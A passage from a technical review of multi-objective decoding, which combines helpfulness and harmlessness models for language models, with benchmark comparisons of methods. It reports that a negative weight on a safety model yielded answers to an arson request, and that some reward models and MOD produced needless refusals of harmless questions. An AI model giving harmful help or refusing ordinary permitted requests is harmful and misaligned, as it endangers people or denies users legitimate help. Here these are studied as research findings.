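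Lin and colleagues tested the methods on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using 11 settings of the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. All the methods started from the same 7B model. In the table below, hypervolume is the size of the region of reward combinations that at least one of a method's results matches or beats, so a larger value means a better Pareto front. The last column shows the weighted sum of the rewards, averaged over the settings.

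| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter merging | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

PARM's results covered the largest region and had the highest weighted reward. GenARM's results covered a larger region than MOD's but had much lower weighted reward, and they clustered together instead of spreading along the Pareto front. MOD also combines separately trained models, so separate training alone can't explain GenARM's low weighted reward.

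PARM also trained for two passes through the data in this test, while the others trained for one, which may have helped it. In a second test with three objectives, PARM and GenARM both trained for one pass, and PARM's lead in hypervolume was larger, with a score of 82.12 against GenARM's 44.38. PARM was faster too, taking 39 seconds to write 512 tokens while GenARM took 48, because it runs one reward model instead of three. These are good reasons to train the objectives together, but neither test compares PARM with exact sampling from a whole-response product.

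### Keeping several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the gap without training anything new. It writes several drafts at once and uses the totals that token-by-token combination discards.

Chan and colleagues start with several empty drafts, each with a weight of 1. At every step, they extend each draft with a token drawn from the ordinary token-by-token combination, then multiply the draft's weight by that combination's total before rescaling. In the two-token example with eight drafts, about four would start with "a". After the second token, each of these would have a weight of 0.6 and each of the others a weight of 1. The drafts starting with "a" would then hold 2.4 of the total weight of 6.4, or 37.5 percent. Picking a finished draft with probability proportional to its weight therefore reproduces the whole-response product.

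In longer texts, a few drafts can end up with nearly all the weight. When the weights become too uneven, the program draws a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. Drafts with high weights may appear several times in the new set, while those with low weights tend to drop out. With one draft, the method is ordinary token-by-token combination, and as the number of drafts grows, it approaches the whole-response product.

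This method lowers a draft's weight only after the models have disagreed, rather than predicting the disagreement as FUDGE does, so it needs enough drafts for some to have taken a better path.

In one test, Chan and colleagues gave Phi-4, a 14B model, two differently worded prompts for sorting words alphabetically. The prompts scored 26.2 and 25.7 percent on their own. Multiplying their probabilities token by token scored 26.2 percent, the same as the first prompt alone, and using ten drafts raised the product's score to 28.5 percent. Across five random seeds, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the last two scores overlap slightly, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not conclusive.

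In the other tests of the product, accuracy tended to rise over the first few drafts and level off by about ten. Redrawing drafts made little difference in a related test of the intersection rule, which takes the smaller probability instead of multiplying the two. Most of the gain apparently came from weighting the drafts.

The extra drafts take time. When writing structured data, Llama 3.1 8B on its own took 0.33 seconds per answer, and combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds. Ten drafts took 4.62 seconds and 75 took 19.54 seconds. Models with different vocabularies have to work one byte at a time, which raised the time for ten drafts to between 76 and 155 seconds. All the test tasks had answers that a program could check, so the results don't show whether extra drafts would improve a conversation or an essay.

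### Does the gap matter in practice?

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may make MOD's output worse. They suggest that energy-based methods, which search over whole responses, could reduce the problem. But they say that switching to greedy token-level decoding causes little loss of performance, and they report good results without any correction.

The MOD paper's comparison with retraining is the most useful evidence of what is lost by combining models one token at a time. A model retrained for one set of weights generates text on its own, so it avoids this loss. On summarising Reddit posts, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness than the retrained models, but it did worse than them when balancing harmlessness and humour. DeRa, which also combines models token by token, performed about as well as retrained models.

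These comparisons suggest that the gap is often no larger than the usual errors from training, but they can't rule out a large gap, because retraining is imperfect too. A retrained model that falls short of its own ideal makes MOD look better by comparison.

We can also expect a small gap in many cases, because the models usually share a reference model and the training penalty keeps them close to it, so their predictions are similar at most steps. Even small differences compound over a long text. If the combined probabilities sum to 0.99 before rescaling at each of 200 steps, the product of those sums is only 0.13. This does no harm if the product is about the same for every response. Token-by-token combination goes wrong when some openings lead to much larger differences between the models than others.

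Requests for harmful advice seem likely to cause this, because a helpful model and a harmless one may accept the same opening but then favor opposite continuations. PARM's answer to a question about how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught reads as though something similar had happened. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it began by offering steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, then recommended accurate claims with valid documentation. Lin and colleagues present answers like this as a successful balance, but the advice hardly fits the opening. One example can't show that combining models token by token caused the mismatch.

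MOD users can check for this problem with little extra computation. At each step, the program records the total before rescaling, using log-probabilities instead of raw logits. It then multiplies the totals within each of several responses sampled from the same prompt. If the products are nearly equal, reweighting the responses would change little. If two products differ by a factor of ten, the combined model is writing one of those responses ten times too often relative to the other.

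## How much of each objective does a given weight deliver?

Even a combination that matched the whole-response product exactly would not deliver each objective in proportion to its weight. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness multiplies the helpfulness reward by 0.7 in the weighted sum, but how helpful the responses become depends on which responses are possible and how their rewards differ.

With two objectives, each choice of weights gives one result, a pair of average rewards, one for each objective. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto front. Researchers usually compare methods by running each at several weightings and plotting the fronts. A method is better if its front lies further out everywhere, but fronts often cross, and then neither method is better overall.

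Hypervolume, the measure on which PARM beat MOD, reduces a front to one number. Suppose a method scores (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) at three weightings. Its hypervolume is 6, the area, measured from (0, 0), of the region that at least one of these results matches or beats. A method that ignored the weights and always scored (2.5, 2.5) would get 6.25, even though it could never give a score of 3 to a user who cared mainly about one objective. Hypervolume is therefore a poor measure of control. It also depends on the corner from which the area is measured, and there is no standard corner, so values from different papers aren't comparable.

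Some papers also measure how well the weights control the results. The span is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average scores over all the weightings. A reversal is a step where an objective's weight goes up but its score goes down. Kendall's tau compares the order of the results with the order of the weights, and is 1 when the two orders match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

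### What the theory predicts

Let w be the weight on the first objective, which leaves 1 − w for the second, and let D be the difference R₁ − R₂. The ideal model from the derivation of MOD can then be written as

P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp([R₂(y) + w D(y)]/β)

As w rises, log P(y) changes at the rate (D(y) − E[D])/β, where E[D] is the average of D over the model's responses. Responses with an above-average D become more likely and the rest become less likely. The average of any quantity A therefore changes at the rate

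Σ P(y) A(y) (D(y) − E[D]) / β = Cov(A, D)/β

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A tends to be high for the same responses as D. The covariance of D with itself is its variance, so choosing A = D gives

rate of change of E[R₁ − R₂] = Var(R₁ − R₂)/β

A variance is never negative. Moving weight to the first objective can therefore never reduce the average of R₁ − R₂.

The earlier example had three equally likely responses with rewards of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1.5, 2), and β = 1. The table shows how the ideal model changes as w rises.

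| w | Average R₁ | Average R₂ | Average R₁ − R₂ | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.67 | −1.17 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.48 | −0.76 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 2.0 |

Equal increases in the weight don't produce equal changes in the outcome. The first increase of 0.25 in the weight raises the difference by 0.41, and the third raises it by 0.64. Equal weights don't produce equal rewards either.

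The average R₁ rises throughout this example, but in other cases it can fall as its weight increases. Its rate of change is [Var(R₁) − Cov(R₁, R₂)]/β, which is negative when the two rewards mostly agree and R₂ varies much more. Suppose there are two equally likely responses, a good one with rewards of 1 and 3 and a bad one with 0 for both. The ideal model for R₂ gives the good response 95 percent of the time, and the ideal model for R₁ only 73 percent. Moving all the weight from R₂ to R₁ would lower the average R₁ from 0.95 to 0.73. The average R₂ would fall even more, so the average of R₁ − R₂ would still rise.

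The penalty makes this possible. The model for R₂ departs further from the reference model because doing so gains it more reward, and this also happens to raise R₁. Without the penalty, both models would always produce the good response.

A weaker penalty can instead let one objective dominate even when both have substantial weight. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple computer game. A fisherman has 200 turns, and on each he can fish or gather wood, with a 50 percent chance of success either way, so he ends up with about 100 items however he divides his time. If the weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, a split that matches them, 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish, scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, whereas gathering only wood scores 60. The best strategy is to only fish until the weight on wood passes 0.5, and then to only gather wood. When He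 and colleagues trained models on the weighted sum at nine weightings, one objective dominated the results.

Language models have a penalty that smooths out such jumps, but the unevenness remains. This is an old problem, and Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, cite a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis on how evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on a front.

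### Merging, retraining and conditioning

MOD is one of several ways to offer a choice of weightings. Parameter merging averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. In the best-known version, rewarded soups, the merged parameters are

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ

where θᵢ stands for all the parameters of the model tuned for objective i. Merging needs as many trained models as MOD, one per objective, but produces a single model that is as fast as any of them. The models must have the same architecture and the same starting point. MOD requires only a shared vocabulary.

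Retraining makes a new model for every weighting. MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains each model by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. MODPO instead adapts DPO (direct preference optimisation) by building the reward implied by a model tuned for one objective into DPO training for the other. Researchers often treat retraining as the standard to match because it optimises the weighted sum directly.

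A weight-conditioned model takes the weights as part of its input. Training uses many weightings and calculates each reward with the weighting the model was given. The weights can be words in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A weight-conditioned language model writes the text itself, whereas PARM conditions a reward model on the weights and uses it to guide another model.

### Does merging have a guarantee?

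Merging takes as much training as MOD and less computation to run, so MOD is worth using only if it gives better results. Shi and colleagues argue that it should, because merging has no general guarantee. They prove that under the KL penalty and most of the alternatives, there are cases where no average of the tuned models' parameters gives the ideal model. Even when some average does, its proportions may differ from the weights on the objectives.

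One of their examples involves attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token matters. Attention multiplies two sets of parameters together, and flipping the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, just as (−2) × (−3) equals 2 × 3. Two models that differ only by such a flip therefore make identical predictions. But merging them by averaging their parameters would average 2 with −2 and 3 with −3, which gives zero for both and destroys what each model had learned. MOD would not be affected, because it combines only the models' predictions.

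Models tuned briefly from the same starting point are very unlikely to differ by an exact flip, so the example shows that merging can fail but not that it often does. Averaging the parameters is identical to averaging the logits if tuning changes only a model's last layer and that layer computes the logits linearly.

MOD's own guarantee covers ideal models and whole responses, which no real system has. Only experiments can show which method does better in practice.

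### MOD's experiments

For summaries, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train one copy for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They tried eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. MOD's front generally lay outside those of merging and retraining.

The second experiment used an assistant trained on Anthropic's collection of conversations, with separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. MOD clearly beat merging on all three pairs of objectives, although retraining did better than MOD on the harmlessness and humour pair. With all three objectives weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than merging's.

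That percentage is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero. If merging had an average reward of 1 and MOD had 1.128, adding a point to every reward would cut the improvement from 12.8 to 6.4 percent without changing either model. MOD's consistent lead on the three fronts is better evidence.

In the safety experiment, the researchers started from Alpaca-7B and trained one model on pairs of responses labelled for quality and another on pairs labelled for safety. They repeated this with four of the penalties discussed earlier. MOD generally beat merging under each penalty. MODPO, which works only with the KL penalty, did slightly better than MOD.

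They then gave the safety model a negative weight, keeping the total at 1.

| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.28 | −8.26 | 15.54 |
| (2, −1) | 7.45 | −11.96 | 19.41 |
| (3, −2) | 8.59 | −13.47 | 22.06 |
| (4, −3) | 8.68 | −13.78 | 22.46 |
| (5, −4) | 7.49 | −14.88 | 22.37 |

The results roughly fit the theory. The difference rose at every step except the last, where it barely changed, while helpfulness first rose and then fell. The first change in weights lowered harmlessness by 3.70 points, but the third lowered it by only 0.31. The fit can't be exact, because separate reward models scored the responses and their scores need not match the rewards implied by training.

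With weights of (5, −4), MOD answered a request for help with arson, while the merged model repeated the word "Start". Shi and colleagues point out that a model tuned for safety can therefore be used to make an unsafe one without further training. This gives companies that let users set the weights a reason to restrict the range.

### Three models with different skills

The last experiment combined three Tülu models, which are tuned versions of Llama 2. CodeTülu 7B specialises in programming, Tülu-HH 13B in safety and Tülu-Ultra 13B in generally well-rated answers. Weights appear in that order.

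| Model or weights | Programming (%) | School mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) | Toxic outputs (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu 7B | 41.68 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.00 |
| Tülu-HH 13B | 26.20 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.00 |
| Tülu-Ultra 13B | 27.40 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.10 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| (0.57, 0.10, 0.33) | 35.37 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 45.12 | 44.0 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

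With weights of (0.75, 0.1, 0.15), the combination beat the code model on all four tests, but Tülu-Ultra scored 5.5 points higher than the combination in mathematics.

With near-equal weights, the combination solved 21.95 percent of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone, but it scored 55.74 percent on general reasoning, more than 6 points above the best single model. A user who treated the weights as shares of each model's ability would have predicted neither result.

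A program usually fails if one important token is wrong. When the models favour different solutions, multiplying their predictions can favour a token that is acceptable to all of them but part of none of the solutions. On reasoning questions, agreement may be useful because the models make different mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Programming performance improved as the code model's weight rose to 0.57 and then 0.75, but the code model alone (a weight of 1) did worse than the mixture at 0.75. The best setting for a skill may therefore be a mixture. Shi and colleagues tried only three weightings, which they say they did not choose carefully, so the best mixture is unknown. The weights on the other two models also changed each time, so the results don't isolate the effect of the code model's weight.

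The theory applies less well here than in the first three experiments, because these models don't share a reference model and the code model learned from example texts instead of rewards.

### Training one model on all the weightings

MOD and merging tune a model for each objective and use a formula, without further training, for the weightings in between. Several papers from 2026 argue that training on these intermediate weightings gives better results and can also use fewer resources.

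Multi-Objective Control (MOC), a method from He and colleagues, puts the weights at the start of the prompt. Its training maximises the weighted reward, but it also puts the rewards on a common scale and penalises large gaps between the scaled rewards and the weights. So in the fishing game, the user's 0.6 becomes a target for the share of wood. MOC's results were close to the requested proportions.

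On Llama 2 7B, MOC beat merging, retraining and Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method that writes target reward scores into the prompt. For humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, against 6.1 for merging and 6.8 for retraining. Its lead was much smaller for harmlessness and helpfulness, where MOC scored 10.2, merging 8.9 and retraining 9.0. He and colleagues tested MOC and merging at eleven weightings but retraining at only five, which puts retraining at a disadvantage because fewer points usually cover a smaller region.

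With two objectives, MOC had almost no advantage in following the order of the weights. Its Kendall's tau was 1.00 on both pairs, the same as for retraining, and merging got 1.00 and 0.96, so even simple averaging of parameters almost always moved the results in the requested direction. With three objectives, MOC's tau fell to 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, so a higher weight on helpfulness often did not produce more of it. Some mismatch is expected, because helpfulness can change with the balance between the other two weights even when its own weight stays the same.

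In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing the control penalty lowered tau from 0.96 to 0.56 and hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3.

### Practising the difficult weightings

MOC trains on a fixed list of weightings. Lee and colleagues found that the best list depends on the objectives. Concentrating on nearly equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness.

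MAESTRO starts by drawing weightings evenly from the whole range, then shifts towards those for which the model currently earns the least reward. The weights appear in the prompt as percentages. The table shows average hypervolumes over five repetitions with Llama 2 7B, and the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bone Soups merges models that were each trained on a mixture of the objectives, weighted, for example, 0.7 and 0.3. Panacea feeds the weights into small matrices inside a single model.

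| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly performed best on both pairs of assistant objectives and took less than half the training time of any other method. Retraining at eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours, and Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's fronts matched or exceeded those from retraining. MOD would need about as much training as rewarded soups, since both use one separately tuned model per objective.

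Training on intermediate weightings doesn't guarantee success, though. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context also use a single model, and both did worse than ordinary merging on the assistant objectives.

On summaries, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups was 0.008, far less than the variation between its own repetitions. It came third on average weighted reward, behind Panacea and Bone Soups. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of conflict between the objectives. They measured how often two reward models preferred the same response in a pair. The models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26 percent of pairs, which is a strong conflict. Those for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on 44 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if they were unrelated.

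The rate formula is consistent with this. Var(R₁ − R₂) equals Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂), so when one reward tends to be high where the other is low, the covariance is negative, which increases the variance and gives the weights more effect. With another pair of summary rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even the retrained models differed only slightly. The summary task on which MOD succeeded may therefore have been a fairly easy test of control.

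Lee and colleagues also found that, on Anthropic's conversations, one harmlessness reward gave high scores to models that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model penalised the same refusals. The tests by He and colleagues appear to use the same reward and conversations. In such a test, part of the effect of a higher weight on harmlessness is more needless refusals. When Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO still ranked first, but the results of Rewards-in-Context fell sharply.

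### Newer models and adapters

Most of the experiments so far used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. Their method, LambdaMix, gives each objective an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original model stays fixed. As in merging, the weights determine how much of each adapter goes into the model. But LambdaMix trains the adapters together, at many different mixtures, and trains each mixture to maximise the reward computed with the same weights.

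On Qwen3.5-9B, moving LambdaMix's weight from one end to the other changed the helpfulness score by 1.93 and the harmlessness score by 1.98. With the most responsive of the other weight-conditioned methods, a model with the weights in its prompt, the scores changed by only 0.30 and 0.38. LambdaMix had one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness, while the prompted model had three and two.

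A control experiment shows why the adapters need to train at different mixtures with matching reward weights. When Karouzos and Aletras kept both the mixture and the reward weights at one half throughout training, the span in helpfulness dropped to 0.12. That version still had a higher hypervolume (0.820) than the prompted model (0.776), even though the prompted model responded more to the weights. These experimental results show the same weakness of hypervolume as the (2.5, 2.5) example.

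LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, both for helpfulness and harmlessness and for solving mathematics problems while following instructions about format and wording. On the mathematics task, the trade-off was especially orderly for Qwen3.6-27B. Raising the weight on accuracy increased accuracy from 47.0 to 95.3 percent and reduced compliance with the instructions from 97.8 to 74.5 percent, with no reversals in either.

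On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, a method called HoE did best on both tasks. HoE trains an adapter for each objective, merges them, and then trains a router to choose among the separate adapters and the merged one. LambdaMix also had trouble rewriting comments to reveal less about their writers. Its usual version, which puts the rewards on a common scale before weighting them, scored 0.386 on Qwen3.5-9B, below HoE's 0.429. Without the rescaling, LambdaMix scored 0.438. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rescaled version gave identical scores at five of the eleven weightings.

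LambdaMix needed one training run with 32,000 generated responses. Merging needed two runs and 64,000 responses, HoE needed three runs and 96,000, and retraining at five weightings needed 160,000. These figures are only a rough guide to training compute, because responses can differ in length and Karouzos and Aletras did not compare training times.

### Where this leaves MOD

None of these three papers includes a test of MOD, so how it compares with the newest weight-conditioned models is uncertain. Those models and MOD both beat merging in most tests, but their hypervolumes aren't directly comparable because they were measured from different reference points. In the earlier, more direct comparison, MOD lost to PARM, which had been trained for longer.

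The method most similar to MOD in the new experiments is PRISM, from *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026). PRISM also combines predictions, but it jointly trains one part for each reward and a shared negative part that resembles an anti-expert. Karouzos and Aletras tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness with the two larger Qwen models. For every PRISM result they measured, some LambdaMix result was better on both scores, or better on one and tied on the other. They ran PRISM in their own training set-up, which may not have suited it. Still, PRISM's jointly trained parts lost so clearly that it would be surprising if MOD's separately trained models had won.

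Weight-conditioning also takes less compute when generating text, because it runs one model while MOD runs one for each objective. Someone training from scratch with a known list of objectives now has little reason to choose MOD.

MOD is more attractive when the tuned models already exist, especially if they differ in size, as the Tülu models do. It can also handle a new objective by adding one more model, while a weight-conditioned model would normally need more training, though MAESTRO may need less than expected. Lee and colleagues trained it on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed only the wording of the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and the model covered most of a front. Its results varied four to five times as much as the untuned model's did with the same prompts.

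## How should the weights be chosen?

Someone setting up a chatbot may know that safety matters more than humour without knowing whether to give it a weight of 0.7. The number is hard to choose because its effect depends on the scale of each reward and on the training penalty β, and because equal changes in the weight don't produce equal changes in the text. The right balance can also differ between requests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, point out that users often can't say how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice about a sensitive political topic.

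Developers can search for good weights on test prompts, let users set them, predict them from each prompt, or compute them to protect whichever objective is doing worst.

### Searching for weights

Shi and colleagues suggest trying different weightings with MOD and keeping the best one, which takes fairly little compute because the models don't need retraining for each weighting. But ranking the results requires a single score, and if that score covers several objectives, someone must already have decided how much each one counts. Son and colleagues add that weights chosen on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts users send later.

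The problem is much easier when accuracy is the only goal. *PAIR* (2026) combines the logits of a "Reader" and a "Reasoner" to answer questions, and measures each one's error as its KL divergence from a stronger model. If the errors are unrelated and average out to zero, the best weight for the Reader is

Reasoner's error / (Reader's error + Reasoner's error)

This calculation gives the Reader a weight of 0.70 on one dataset, where the Reasoner's error is 2.3 times the Reader's, and 0.83 on another, where it is about five times the Reader's. A similar calculation can't determine how to weight safety relative to humour, because there is no stronger model whose balance between them is correct by definition.

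### Letting users set the weights

Users don't need to know the right weights in advance if they can adjust them with a slider and look at the results. This works only if the rewards have comparable scales and the text changes fairly evenly as the slider moves.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar et al.) meets the first requirement with the rescaling described earlier, which stops an objective with widely spread scores from dominating. If three candidate continuations score 1, 2 and 3 for helpfulness, the rescaled scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Reward model scores of 10, 20 and 30 would give the same rescaled values.

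Swiss-Knife scores candidate text instead of mixing logits. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, drafts seven candidates for the next step of the response. Three adapters on a 7B model, tuned for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score each candidate. Swiss-Knife rescales these scores and adds them up using the user's weights. It then compares candidates in pairs, as in a chess tournament, and samples one with a probability that depends on its tournament rating and its score.

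Without rescaling, the typical spread of the scores was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and only 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights, honesty would have had about 9 percent of the influence instead of a third. When the researchers switched off the rescaling, honesty fell from 0.660 to 0.414 and quality from 0.792 to 0.596, while safety barely changed. This fits the prediction that honesty loses influence without rescaling, but the test also removed the rescaling that balances the scores against the tournament ratings, so the unequal spreads may not explain the whole drop.

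Karmakar and colleagues compared six methods on 120 prompts at seven weightings, with a 32B model as the judge. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so it falls sharply if any of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Untuned 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best of several responses | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
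| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

MOD refused 66.6 percent of the prompts and Swiss-Knife refused 27.5 percent. However, the table is poor evidence against mixing logits. When one objective has all the weight, MOD and rewarded soups both reduce to the single model tuned for that objective, so they should score about the same. But with all the weight on helpfulness, rewarded soups scored 0.688 and MOD scored 0.494. MOD also scored lower when either of the other two objectives had all the weight. Much of the gap must therefore come from something other than how the methods combine models, such as the adapters or the sampling settings.

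Swiss-Knife's lead over the 7B model also calls for some caution, because the small drafting model wrote all of Swiss-Knife's text and the comparison doesn't include that model on its own. Swiss-Knife was slow too, generating 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 8.1 for MOD and 24.5 for the 7B model alone.

More importantly for a slider, the weights had little effect. The correlation between the requested weight and the resulting score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two of the mixed weightings. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the steering is weak. Rescaling makes the weights independent of the units, but the weights still have little effect when the candidates are too similar.

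### Spacing the outcomes evenly

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) addresses the second requirement by choosing weights whose results are evenly spaced along the Pareto front. It defines Φ(w) as the fraction of the front's total length that lies between the results at weights 0 and w. To divide the front into four equal parts, we choose the weights at which Φ is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1.

In the earlier example with three responses and two rewards, moving the weight from 0 to 0.25 covers 19 percent of the front, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 covers 29 percent. Weights of about 0, 0.32, 0.55, 0.76 and 1 give evenly spaced results. A slider could label these weights 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, so users would choose an outcome instead of a weight.

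For most problems, nobody knows Φ in advance, so SURF estimates it in rounds:

1. Train a model at each of several evenly spaced weights.
2. Measure the average rewards and the distances between neighbouring results.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the accumulated distances and use it to update the estimate of Φ.
4. Read off new weights, continue training the models with them, and repeat from step 2.

The language-model test used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. Unevenness, measured as the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring results divided by the mean gap, fell from 0.65 with even weights to 0.30 with SURF, and hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03. These results are encouraging, but the model is very small and the task has only two objectives.

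Jiang and colleagues didn't apply SURF to logit mixing. It should take much less compute there, because testing a new weight would require generating some text with MOD instead of training another model.

Even spacing doesn't guarantee good results. In a simple treasure-hunting game, parameter merging produced the most evenly spaced results of all the methods, but they fell well short of the true front. Distances along the front also depend on the units of the rewards. If one reward is ten times as large as the other, SURF spaces the results mostly by that reward, so the rewards need a common scale first.

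### Predicting the weights from the prompt

A fixed weighting gives the objectives the same weights for a request for a joke as for a question about medication. Preference Orchestrator instead predicts weights for each prompt. It takes responses that people preferred, scores each one with a reward model for every objective, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. It then trains a small model to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

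Liu and colleagues reason that people prefer a response because it balances the objectives well, so its scores should show which objectives matter for that prompt. But a high score may only mean that an objective was easy to satisfy. A good cake recipe might score 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27 (at a temperature of 1). Harmlessness gets most of the weight only because cake recipes are harmless anyway. The difference in scores between the preferred and the rejected response would probably be a better guide.

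They also present a proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the ideal. Showing that the shortfall of predicted weights disappears with enough data would require an upper bound.

The experiments are more persuasive. In one, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on four objectives: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the answers.

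| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (win rate, %) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for every prompt | 41.4 | 44.2 | 7.20 |
| Weights predicted from the prompt | 47.3 | 63.5 | 7.93 |
| Best other method | 44.1 | 62.0 | 7.97 |

Predicted weights clearly beat equal weights, but equal weights were a weak baseline. On Arena-Hard, they did worse than ordinary training on example answers (48.5 percent). Predicted weights had little or no advantage over the best other method on each test.

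In the other experiment, LLaMA-7B received the weights in its prompt. Training on predicted weights gave better results than training on random ones, even when the text was generated with equal weights. This shows that the predictions help in choosing weights for training, but not that they suit individual prompts. Neither experiment combined logits. The predicted weights could be passed directly to MOD, but this is untested.

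The prompt may also contain too little information about the user. Son and colleagues cite methods that predict weights from a user's earlier conversations, and evidence that demographic information does not reliably indicate what an individual wants.

### Changing the weights from token to token

The best balance may change within a response. *DLLG* (2026) mixes logits and uses a small extra model to predict a separate weight for each expert at every token. Each weight is between 0 and 1, but the weights need not sum to 1, so the small model also controls the temperature.

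*Incremental Multilingual Text2Cypher with Adapter Combination* (2026) predicts weights once per input, for adapters that turn questions in different languages into database queries. It learns the weights by mixing the adapters' logits, then uses them to merge the adapters' parameters, so only one model has to run.

Learning weights this way depends on having correct answers to train on. The right next token in a database query is known, but when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, any training answer already reflects somebody's choice of how to balance them. Weights that change at every token are also harder to interpret because, unlike MOD's, they don't correspond to one weighted sum of rewards.

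### Protecting the worst-served objective

Robust multi-objective decoding, or RMOD, doesn't need anyone to state the weights. Son and colleagues set up a contest between two sides. One side chooses a distribution P over the next block of text to make the weighted reward as high as possible. The other side chooses the weights to make it as low as possible, which means putting weight on whatever P serves worst. In symbols, the contest is

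max over P, min over w: λ Σ wᵢVᵢ(P) − KL(P‖P_ref)

Vᵢ(P) is the average reward that a value function predicts for objective i if the next block comes from P, and λ plays the role of 1/β. For any fixed weights, the best P is P_ref(y) × exp(λ Σ wᵢVᵢ(y)), rescaled to sum to one. Substituting this into the formula leaves a problem in the weights alone, which is to find the w that minimises

log Σ P_ref(y) × exp(λ Σ wᵢVᵢ(y))

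This function is convex, so a program can find the minimum by repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower its value. At the minimum, all objectives with a positive weight have the same predicted reward, and any objective with a weight of zero has a predicted reward at least as high.

In the three-response example, with λ = 1, equal weights give average rewards of 1.00 and 1.20. The worst-case weights, 0.58 and 0.42, bring both rewards to 1.09, and the average of the two hardly changes.

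RMOD generates text using the block-by-block procedure described earlier, with 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. Before choosing each block, it recalculates the weights, starting from equal weights and adjusting them towards the minimum for those candidates.

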